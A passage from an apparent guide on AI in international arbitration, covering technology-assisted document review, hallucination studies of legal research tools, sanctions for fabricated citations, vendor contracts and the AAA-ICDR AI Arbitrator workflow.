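The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the contract lawyers had to code 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reach it. Cormack and Grossman recommend a cheaper method that learned from only 2,000 of those lawyers' decisions and did about as well as the language model. They developed that method, so they are not neutral, but the other side was not entirely detached either. Redgrave's lead author presented the results on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi, the review company that supported the study, described itself as a neutral participant in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) while calling the language-model tool a "defensible" alternative.

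All these percentages come from a sample in which one expert found 73 relevant documents. The 95% interval for the language model runs from 78% to 94%. The expert's judgment is also open to dispute, since the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they considered relevant. Before blaming the software for low recall, counsel should check whether the people involved agree on what counts as relevant.

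The study also shows how a vendor's design can limit a decision that belongs to counsel. The older software ranks documents continuously, so counsel can stop at any point. The language-model tool sorts documents into a few categories, such as "responsive" and "marginal", and Cormack and Grossman found only two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them. They could not compare costs because Relativity declined to quantify its charges. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential.

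### How courts treat the method

*Pyrrho* was the first English judgment to approve technology-assisted review. The claim was worth tens of millions of pounds, and manual review of 3.1 million files would have cost several million. The software was estimated to cost between about £182,000 and £469,000, plus monthly hosting. Matthews also thought that applying one senior lawyer's approach to the whole collection would be more consistent than using dozens or even hundreds of junior reviewers. The parties had agreed on the method, and the trial was 16 months away, which left time to try another method if the software failed.

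Three months later, in *BCA Trading*, an English court approved the method against the wishes of one party, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of Predictive Coding in the UK Continues to Grow*. An Irish judge had already done the same in 2015, on the condition that the process was sufficiently transparent. In a passage Matthews quotes, the judge required checks that made each stage "capable of independent verification". The judge also noted that agreeing on the method in advance makes a court more likely to regard a missed document as bad luck than as concealment.

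American courts have now applied similar reasoning to language models. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, LinkedIn planned to let Relativity's tool make the final decisions on relevance. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* reports that on 30 June 2026 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, denied all three of the plaintiffs' demands about the plan. LinkedIn could use search terms to remove files before running the tool, and it did not have to hand over error rates or estimates of what the tool had missed. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the ordinary standards of reasonableness and proportionality apply unless the other side shows a specific deficiency.

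The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it settles less than some headlines suggest. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs never challenged the use of AI for the final decisions. Two days after Beeler signed the order, another court in the same district required a party to produce a sample, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. That paper adds that the result in *Schulte* may have depended on the parties' agreed protocol.

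Requiring a party to show a specific deficiency before it can obtain the figures is awkward, because the party often needs the figures to find the deficiency. But the rule exists for good reason, since lawyers can spend months arguing about how the other side searched and never get to the dispute itself. A party that wants the figures should have their disclosure written into the protocol before the review begins.

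### What a tribunal can order and what it cannot see

Arbitration has no well-known counterpart to these rulings because procedural orders usually stay confidential. In a 2018 Queen Mary survey, only 8% of respondents frequently or always used AI, including technology-assisted review. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Artificial Intelligence a Driver for Efficiency in International Arbitration* (2020) reported that parties rarely discussed the method with each other or with the tribunal. There were also no rules or best-practice guidance on it.

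Tribunals nevertheless have the powers they need. Many follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which let them order a party to produce specific documents or categories of documents, and to specify search terms or people whose files should be searched. A tribunal can also ask how a party searched, order another search or appoint an expert to test the first one. If a party fails to produce a document and has no good explanation, the tribunal may draw an adverse inference.

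But the tribunal cannot see the 440,000 discarded documents, the lawyers' coding decisions or the documents withheld as privileged. Reading even a small part of this material would be expensive, and an arbitrator who read the withheld documents to decide whether they were privileged might be unable to disregard them afterwards. The International Bar Association's rules allow an independent expert to review such a document instead.

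In the Brazilian case, the owner might suspect that the contractor had missed or hidden messages about steel. The tribunal could reasonably ask the contractor for five numbers: how many files it collected, how many it removed before ranking, how many fell below the cut-off, how many of those it sampled, and how many in the sample were relevant. Counsel need these numbers anyway, so reporting them takes minutes. If the tribunal also asks for a breakdown by language, it could discover the problem with the Portuguese documents without opening any of them.

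Repeating a search can be very expensive. *Pyrrho* quotes an earlier judge's account of *Digicel v Cable & Wireless*, in which an English court made the defendants redo their search at an extra cost of about £2 million. A party that waits until after the award to complain about missing documents is in a worse position. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Electronically Stored Information Discovery in Arbitration* finds that American courts usually confirm awards despite complaints that the arbitrator excluded discovery, even if they think the arbitrator's analysis was wrong. Deliberate concealment is more serious, and fraud is a ground for challenging an award in England and elsewhere.

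### Counsel's duty to supervise the review company

The tribunal has no direct authority over the review company, so counsel is responsible for day-to-day supervision. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008), a lawyer may outsource legal work but remains responsible to the client for ensuring it is done competently. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the outside staff act compatibly with the lawyer's own professional duties.

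The Association suggests checking references, asking how the company hires, and investigating the security of its premises and computer network. For sensitive work, it also mentions the company's recycling and refuse disposal. It recommends a written confidentiality agreement and tells lawyers to verify that the company isn't working for the client's opponent on the same or a closely related matter. In the Brazilian case, the contractor's lawyers should ask whether the owner has hired the same review company.

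A law firm that outsources document review typically lacks close control over the reviewers, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before sharing confidential information with them. If the firm bills the cost to the client as an expense, it may add a reasonable amount for overhead and supervision, but it may add a profit margin only if the client has agreed to one.

The Association extended this guidance to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become experts. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. They also need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter does not count as consent.

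Both opinions interpret model rules, so an American lawyer still has to check the rules of the relevant state. English solicitors have a shorter and broader rule in the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code, which makes a law firm accountable for compliance when it works through others, including people it contracts with. American and English regulators can discipline a lawyer who never asked what the review company's engineers or the vendor were doing, though they cannot discipline the engineers or the vendor.

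#### Confidentiality and subcontractors

The usual reference on data security is the Cybersecurity Protocol for International Arbitration (2019), published by the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA), the New York City Bar Association (NYC Bar) and the International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR). It is a framework for deciding which security measures are reasonable in a particular case, and Principle 11 gives the tribunal the authority to determine those measures. The second edition, the *ICCA-NYC Bar-CPR Protocol on Cybersecurity in International Arbitration* (2022), kept the general principles and added a sample procedure for personal data breaches.

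The commentary on Principle 3 deals expressly with document review companies. The tribunal will not actually control them, and they "may not suffer directly" from a security incident, so the party that gives them the documents should make sure that they know the measures, have the technical ability to comply and agree to do so.

Principle 3 also covers people who are "indirectly" involved, which should include subcontractors. A review company may use freelance reviewers, a cloud host and another company's language model. In practice the contractor's lawyers deal only with the review company, so they need a list of everyone who will receive the files. Without it, they could not tell the tribunal who had received the engineer's mailbox. The review company also has to impose the same measures on each recipient.

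### When counsel may rely on the technical report

At the end of a review, the company normally gives counsel a report with a recall figure. Counsel cannot repeat the whole review and do not have to. Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a subset of the documents and found them accurate, they may not need to read the rest themselves.

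The same reasoning works for document review if the test used documents from the case at hand. A vendor's accuracy figures from other cases are not enough, for reasons that belong with the discussion of legal research software. The report should contain:

- the number of files removed before the ranking, and the reason for removing them;
- the number of discards, the size of the sample and the way the company drew it;
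- the names of the people who read the sample, and whether they could see the software's scores;
- the number of relevant documents in the sample, with an interval as well as the recall figure;
- any change to the software, the prompt or the relevance criteria during the review.

With that information, counsel may reasonably rely on the company for the statistics and for the account of how the software ran, but not for the choice of criteria. A company can follow bad instructions perfectly and still report 95% recall, because the people who check the sample apply the same bad instructions. Counsel should therefore read some of the documents on both sides of the cut-off before signing anything that describes the search as reasonable.

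### Who pays if privileged documents leak

The review company might accidentally send the owner a memo in which the contractor's lawyers rate their chances of winning at 40%. The contractor could ask the tribunal to order the memo's return and forbid its use, but the owner's negotiators would still remember the number.

The contractor is likely to pay first. If the leak breached security measures adopted for the arbitration or was otherwise a security incident, Principle 13 of the Protocol allows the tribunal to divide the related costs among the parties and impose sanctions on them. It doesn't provide for charging the review company. Under Principle 14, the Protocol doesn't establish any standard of liability, so the contractor needs a basis outside the Protocol for recovering its loss.

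Whom the contractor can claim against depends largely on who hired the review company. If the contractor did, it can claim against the company under their contract. If its law firm did, the contractor would normally claim against the firm for poor supervision, and the firm would then claim against the company, subject to any limit on liability in their contract. A firm that had checked the company's references, agreed on a procedure for privileged documents and tested a sample would have a decent defence, so the contractor might recover nothing from the firm.

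Proving the amount would also be difficult. The contractor could show what it spent on getting the memo back, but would struggle to prove that it would have received a better settlement if the owner had never seen the 40% figure.

The parties can reduce the damage by agreeing at the start that an accidental production doesn't waive privilege and that the recipient must return the document. Such an agreement protects them less against outsiders. In the United States, a federal rule lets a federal court order that a disclosure in a case before it does not waive privilege in other federal or state proceedings. The rule doesn't give private tribunals this power, so a supplier who later sues the contractor in an American court could argue that the memo is no longer privileged.

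## Legal research software: what a vendor's assurance is worth

Counsel can test a document review by sampling the files it discarded, because the collection is fixed, but legal research has no fixed collection to sample. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that an AI-written answer is a single piece of writing, so a lawyer who assesses one answer learns little about the next. Lawyers therefore depend heavily on what vendors say about their research products.

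### Testing the claim "hallucination-free"

In 2023 and 2024 the two dominant American legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, added AI chatbots to their research services. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the user's question, so that the model can base its answer on the documents instead of its training data.

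*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) tested three of these products on 202 questions about American law. The researchers registered the questions before running them, so they could not pick ones the products failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or a change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question in by hand and graded the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. An extra grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

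| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is derived from the other three, and it changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but seldom gave a complete answer. GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated more often overall than any of the three. But when the two Thomson Reuters products answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

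LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, but an answer could meet that promise and still be false. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It named and linked to a real case, although a different judge had written the opinion.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, an error that is harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and filtered out overruled cases at that point. A lawyer who checked every citation in the answer could still have missed the error, because the sentence stating the overruled rule had no citation.

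#### How the vendors replied

Thomson Reuters answered that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which used the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company said that the Stanford questions included types it rarely or never saw. LexisNexis said that Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis explained that it promised real linked citations, "not perfection", and that users should check any citation without a link.

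The study's first version also drew a fair complaint. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) noted that the study had applied the "nearly zero" claim to Ask Practical Law AI, when the executive had been talking about AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that product. It granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the others.

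The objection about question types has some merit, because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use. But even 90% accuracy would not justify skipping the checks. If a brief depends on 20 research answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, there is an 88% chance that at least one is wrong.

The percentages are out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the test and both companies have changed their tools since.

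### Independent results from 2025 and 2026

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 American research questions. The specialist products scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers, who could use any research tool without generative AI, scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi, one of the participating vendors. However, the specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their citations. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, which is common in international arbitration.

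Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that the benchmark included none of the market leaders. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with bad scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make the industry's tools look better than they are.

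*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools from the two big publishers on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws it should have found, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave fewer false positives but found only 29% of the laws.

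A lawyer can catch a false "yes" by reading the cited statute, but a missing law is as hard to notice as an omission from a summary. Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. In the invented Brazilian dispute, counsel might receive six real cases on contractual notice and never learn of the seventh, which went the other way.

The test covered fifty-state surveys, which differ greatly from most arbitration research. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. Their answer key came from US Department of Labor lawyers and omitted many valid laws, so the commercial products' exact scores are uncertain.

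False citations have not declined steadily with newer ChatGPT models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of these models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less familiar cases, which take longer to check.

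Models also often pick a wrong answer when none of the available answers is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested six inexpensive language models on 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. Every question had a "none of these" option, which was correct for 1,670 of them because Demir had replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case. On those 1,670, the models picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time. They ran at low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. But arbitration lawyers are often in a similar position, researching questions that no published decision squarely answers.

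All of these tests used American law. A lawyer preparing for a hearing in Singapore can learn from them which mistakes to look for, but not how often a tool will make them on Singapore or English law.

### How false research passed through two law firms

*Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Co.* was an insurance dispute in California. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to deal with arguments about privileged documents. Wilner handled the matter through JAMS, a private company that also supplies arbitrators, which makes the case a closer parallel to arbitration than most court proceedings. Wilner's May 2025 order for the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) follows the errors from one lawyer to the next:

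1. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief. In a declaration that the ABA Journal quotes, the lawyer named CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, both Thomson Reuters products, and Google Gemini.
2. The lawyer sent the outline to K&L Gates, which represented the same client, without mentioning AI. Nobody at K&L Gates asked.
3. Lawyers at K&L Gates put the research into the brief, and the firm submitted it. Apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.
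4. Wilner could not find two authorities and e-mailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent a corrected brief without those two, but with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The covering e-mail thanked Wilner for catching errors "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI.
5. Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, and their sworn statements finally revealed where the research had come from.

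The order does not establish which of the three tools produced which error, so *Lacey* does not prove that a specialist product invented a case. One of the errors was a long quotation attributed to a real decision, *National Steel Products*. Wilner looked up the decision on Westlaw's ordinary database and found that it did not contain the passage. Any of the lawyers could have done the same. At ten minutes each, checking all 27 citations would have taken four and a half hours.

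Each firm had a different chance to stop the errors. The lawyer who wrote the outline knew about the AI and could have checked the research or at least warned colleagues. The lawyers at K&L Gates did not know, but they had a duty to check any research before submitting it, whatever its origin. They also received the clearest warning when the special master, Wilner, told them that two authorities could not be found. He wrote that the lawyers erred "perhaps most egregiously" in the resubmission, and he found their collective conduct tantamount to bad faith.

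Wilner struck out the briefs and refused the further disclosure they had sought. The two firms had to pay the other side $26,100 for Wilner's fees and $5,000 towards its legal costs, a total of $31,100. Wilner imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer and required nothing from the vendors. The client, whom Wilner called blameless, paid none of the money but lost the chance to obtain the documents.

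An English firm made much the same second mistake that July, according to Legal Futures. Its opponents could not find two of the cases it had cited and asked for copies. The firm did not reply. It withdrew the application and resubmitted it without the cases, telling the court that it had submitted the earlier version "in error". The cases were fictitious, and the court later made the firm pay wasted costs, which are legal costs that lawyers must bear themselves because of their conduct.

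### Counsel's duty to check

A month after *Lacey*, England's High Court decided two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent authorities. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on research that someone else did with AI, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. Under that rule, K&L Gates could not have defended itself by pointing to Ellis George. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators.

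Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. According to A&O Shearman, courts in Singapore have ordered lawyers to pay costs personally, while French courts have so far only warned them. The barristers' chambers Outer Temple reports that a judge in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own common-law courts, reviewed *Ayinde* and found that a lawyer had been reckless in failing to verify AI research. Morgan Lewis' *ADGM Courts Judgment Serves as a Warning Regarding Proper Use of AI* (2026) reports a bill of AED 282,508, or about $77,000. The lawyer had cited limits on time and fees, but the court said that lawyers who cannot do the work competently should withdraw.

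Blaming the database has not helped lawyers either. In *Jonathan David Sheppard v Jillion LLC* (2025), a case before Qatar's QICDRC, a Dubai lawyer attributed false citations partly to "secondary sources / incomplete case law databases". An incomplete database can explain why a lawyer missed a case, but not why the lawyer cited one that does not exist.

Somebody has to check that a cited case exists, then read the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence in the brief. Charlotin maintains a public database of matters in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Demir puts the total at 2,203 in October 2026. In 933 of those matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Searching for the case name would not have revealed that error.

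Most sanctions by arbitral tribunals stay confidential. The one over fabricated citations in *LaPaglia* became public only because Valve mentioned it in court. A tribunal often has less choice than Wilner had about who should pay. It usually orders the party to pay costs, and the party then has to recover the money from its own lawyers. Some rules go further. Those of the London Court of International Arbitration, for example, let a tribunal reprimand a lawyer in writing.

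The law firm Freshfields suggests that tribunals could require parties to certify that a human has reviewed their submissions for accuracy. A bare certificate may change little. Williams describes an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring verification. A more useful certificate would name the person who opened each authority and the database they used. It would be tedious to prepare, but signing it without doing the work would be much harder to excuse.

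#### Whether software can do the checking

Vendors and researchers are building tools to check citations automatically. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best system, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors the researchers had planted in excerpts from briefs, but just over half of the wrong page references. Its combined score for completeness and precision implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

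Demir instead accepted a language model's answer only when a separate model, designed to estimate probabilities, chose the same one. This halved the number of wrong citations. Counsel could use either method to decide what to read first, but a clean result from one AI tool should not count as verification of another's output.

### Seven kinds of vendor support

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows lighter checking if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, and Ciarb encourages users to make enquiries about it. But some vendor answers are more useful than others. A sales team may provide an auditor's report on data storage but only a marketing claim about accuracy.

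| Kind of support | What makes it reliable | What only the vendor knows | What the user must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage and retention | An independent audit report and a contract term with a deletion date | Where backups are and which staff can open them | Whether the audit covers the AI product and the account has the right settings |
| Training on client data | A contractual ban that also covers the model developer | What went into a training run | Exceptions for "service improvement" or user feedback |
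| Version changes | A contractual duty to give notice, and a version number on each answer | What changed and why | Whether the tool still passes the user's earlier tests |
| Access logs | A complete log that the user can export | Access by the vendor's own staff | Whether the people in the log had permission |
| Accuracy rates | A published method, independent grading and a test on the user's own questions | What customers usually ask | Whether the rate fits this task, law and version |
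| Help with configuration | Better results on the user's own questions | How each setting changes the search | Whether the chosen sources and dates suit the case |
| Explanation of one output | A record of the search and the documents retrieved | Which passages reached the model | The cited source itself |

Users have to rely most heavily on a vendor's assurances about how it stores client data and whether it trains on that data, because they cannot inspect its servers or training data themselves. Auditors can check storage, and a contract gives the user a remedy if the vendor breaks its promises. A ban on training is harder to verify, because even an auditor may struggle to prove that no client document ever entered a training set. Counsel may prefer not to upload very sensitive files at all.

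A good security report does not show that a tool does legal research well. New York's court system makes this distinction in its AI policy. Its technology division approves tools for staff, and Williams explains that approval means a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

LexisNexis told customers in 2024 to expect improvements "on a week-by-week basis", so the results of a test in January may no longer hold in March. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during their study and could not tell whether the publisher or the developer of the underlying model was responsible. Counsel can keep a short list of questions with known answers and rerun it after each announced change, and once before an important filing in case there has been an unannounced one.

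An access log is good evidence of who opened a file and when. It can show that an assistant uploaded the Brazilian engineer's mailbox without permission. It can also show that an associate opened a case before citing it, but not that the associate read it.

A vendor's accuracy figure rarely applies to a particular case. The vendor may count only invented cases as errors, as LexisNexis did with linked citations, although counsel also care about real cases that do not support the point. The test questions may come from another country's law or an easier kind of research, and the software may have changed since the test. A vendor that grades its own product also has an interest in the result, even if its graders are careful. Only the vendor knows what its customers usually ask, so it would make a claim like "approximately 90%" far more useful by publishing a representative set of those questions,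 with confidential details removed.

A small test by the user can quickly expose a bad tool, but it cannot show that a tool is good enough to use unchecked. Suppose counsel asks a tool 60 questions about construction disputes, all with known answers, and it gets every one right. At the usual 95% confidence level, its error rate on questions of that kind could still be nearly 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis' terms of service prohibited programmatic access, so a customer could not simply run hundreds of questions by script.

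Lawyers probably undervalue vendors' help with configuring research software. On 24 questions in the test by Afane and colleagues, Lexis+ AI was 66% accurate when it surveyed all the states at once and 83% when it searched three at a time, and half of its answers changed between the two modes. A support engineer who knows which mode works better can improve research without seeing the case, and counsel can check the advice by comparing results.

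**Explanations.** Counsel might ask the vendor why its tool treated the engineer's e-mail as notice. The vendor may be able to produce the search record and show that the software retrieved a case about a different contract clause. The vendor can use that record to fix the product, and counsel can use it to decide which other answers to recheck. But the record doesn't show whether the e-mail was notice, and asking the chatbot for an explanation only produces more text to verify. To check a single answer, counsel will get better evidence from reading the cited case for ten minutes than from anything the vendor can say.

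### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons for refusing to guarantee an answer. The answer depends on the question, which the lawyer writes. A lawyer might ask whether a late steel delivery justifies an extension of time without mentioning that the contract requires written notice. The software may answer that question correctly, but the answer may not apply to the contract. The vendor cannot spot the omission because it cannot read the confidential file, and clients would not want it to.

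The lawyer also decides what to do with the software's answer. Thomson Reuters warned on the home page of AI-Assisted Research that the tool could "occasionally produce inaccuracies" and told users to do additional research. The company also says that customers found the tool valuable even after noticing mistakes, because they could correct them quickly with the references provided. In the Vals results, lawyers working without AI made more mistakes than the software did, which supports the broader point that a fallible tool can still be useful.

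Users control less than the vendors' argument suggests. In the test by Afane and colleagues, Westlaw's survey tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut much of the context that made their questions precise. The vendor also decides which documents the search covers, how the software handles overruled cases and when to install a new model. It would be unfair to hold counsel solely responsible for the effects of choices that the vendor does not disclose. It would be sensible to hold the vendor responsible for the design and the truth of its advertising, and counsel for what they file.

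### What to get in the contract

That division has little effect unless the contract reflects it. Marketing claims tend to be broader than anything a vendor would warrant. In *Beyond chatbots*, on its website, Thomson Reuters promises "Verified citations" and outputs traceable to verifiable sources. But an answer can be traceable to a verifiable source and still be wrong, as the one about Judge Wilgarten was. Before relying on such a claim to buy a product, counsel should ask what the vendor has verified and whether it will put the answer in the contract.

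A vendor can warrant that every cited authority exists in its database, that each quotation matches the stored text, and that a warning appears beside any case its records mark as overruled. It cannot sensibly warrant that a case will persuade a tribunal, because it knows nothing about the dispute. If a vendor advertises reliable citations but won't warrant that the cited authorities exist, the buyer has reason to doubt the advertisement.

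Model changes need their own clause. Counsel may want notice before a change, continued access to the old version for a short period, and a right to cancel if the new version performs worse on agreed questions. A vendor that licenses its model from another company may be unable to keep the old version running if that company retires it, but the vendor can still promise to pass on any notice it receives.

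Compensation is the weakest part of most arrangements, because contracts for business software often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the contractor's lawyers in the Brazilian case pay $12,000 a year for a research tool under such a contract. They cite a case that the tool invented and have to pay $77,000 in costs, the amount in the Abu Dhabi case. Even if they prove that the vendor broke a warranty, they recover at most $12,000 and must pay at least $65,000 themselves. The vendor would also argue that it had warned them to check and they hadn't.

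Small firms and individual arbitrators can seldom negotiate a higher liability cap. Their professional insurance is more likely to pay for a loss, so they should check whether the policy covers AI-assisted work and whether it excludes fines or wasted costs. The client's realistic claim is against its own lawyers.

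## The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator: a tool designed by the institution

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) both supplies the AI Arbitrator and administers the cases that use it. It commissioned the software, tests it, writes the rules for its use and keeps the roster of arbitrators who check its drafts. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator are therefore tied more closely to their supplier than a law firm is to a research software vendor, whose subscription the firm can cancel if it loses faith in the product.

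The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the tool's launch on 3 November 2025. Only construction disputes with two parties and no hearing qualified, and the National Law Review put the upper limit at $25,000. Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, explained the choice of a "closed-universe" case type in its *MAICON 2025 Highlights*. The file in such a case contains all the evidence, and nobody has to judge whether a witness is honest. These disputes were already fairly cheap to arbitrate. Brauer (2026) notes in *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* that a single arbitrator typically handles them for a fixed fee.

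### From opt-in to signature

The invented Brazilian dispute would be far too big for this tool, so this section uses a smaller one. A roofer claims $18,000 from a general contractor for replacing rotten boards under an old roof. The contract requires a written change order for extra work. The roofer has only a text message from the contractor's site manager: "Do what you have to, we'll fix the paperwork later."

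Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the workflow on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the case would run like this:

1. The roofer files online, pays $2,500 and agrees to use the AI Arbitrator. The contractor has 10 business days to agree as well. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the $2,500 and, where the contract calls for AAA arbitration, moves the case to an ordinary procedure.
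2. The roofer submits arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The contractor responds and the roofer replies, with 10 business days for each step.
3. The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties correct any mistakes. It then generates a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
4. The software prepares a summary of the key issues, which the human arbitrator reviews and edits.
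5. The software analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs and issues the award.

The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, so steps 4 to 7 normally have to fit into a week. That is enough time for a small file, since an arbitrator who reads 40 pages an hour would need seven and a half hours for 300 pages.

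The arbitrator's pay may be a bigger problem than the deadline. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's compensation, so the parties pay no more for a longer review. IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, gives the AAA's 2024 flat rate for arbitrators in expedited commercial cases as $1,350, or $1,450 in California and New York. If arbitrators receive $1,350 for an AI Arbitrator case, one who spends seven and a half hours on the file and four on the draft earns about $117 an hour, and would earn nearly three times that by skipping the file.

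The software also picks the arbitrator. Under rule R-7, "the AI Arbitrator will select a single human Arbitrator" from the AAA's national roster. According to Dechert, an AI conflict check comes first. If a party objects, for example on grounds of bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator, but the software chooses the replacement too. The rules contain no selection criteria. A rota would be harmless, but a system that favoured arbitrators who finish quickly would gradually select for people who change little. There is no evidence that the AAA's system does this, and the AAA could settle the question by publishing the criteria.

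#### What the parties can check

The AAA calls the parties the "first level of human oversight" because they review the summaries before the arbitrator relies on them. This is an advantage over having a tribunal summarise the file privately. If the summary stated that the site manager had approved the roofer's *price*, the contractor could point out that the message mentions no price.

The quality of this check depends on who performs it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* (2025), small companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of its commercial and construction cases. A roofer without a lawyer can tell whether the summary quotes the text message correctly, but may not notice that it leaves out the best legal argument, which is that the contractor had waived the written-order requirement.

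The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a system that analyses only the materials submitted in each case, without outside or public sources. This restriction should reduce invented authorities, but it disadvantages a party that cites no law. Rule R-6 likewise limits the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the submissions. Its wording does not make clear whether the arbitrator may look up a statute that neither side mentioned.

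The parties also never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in its reasoning before the decision becomes binding. Suppose the analysis overlooks a clause under which only the contractor's head office can approve extra work. The contractor would discover this in the signed award, and by then the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

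The AAA has a decent reason to withhold the draft, since the loser would use any preview to argue the case again. But Californian judges often publish tentative rulings before a hearing and deal with the arguments that follow. Giving both sides two days to point out factual errors in the analysis would use up a little of the time saved, but it would add two readers who are motivated to find them.

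### Who built it and who controls it

The AAA approached QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, to work together on building the system. According to McKinsey, lawyers and dispute resolution experts from the AAA annotated the arguments, evidence and decisions in more than a thousand past construction cases. QuantumBlack's staff also worked with arbitrators to turn their methods into prompts and "agents", programs that each handle one part of the task.

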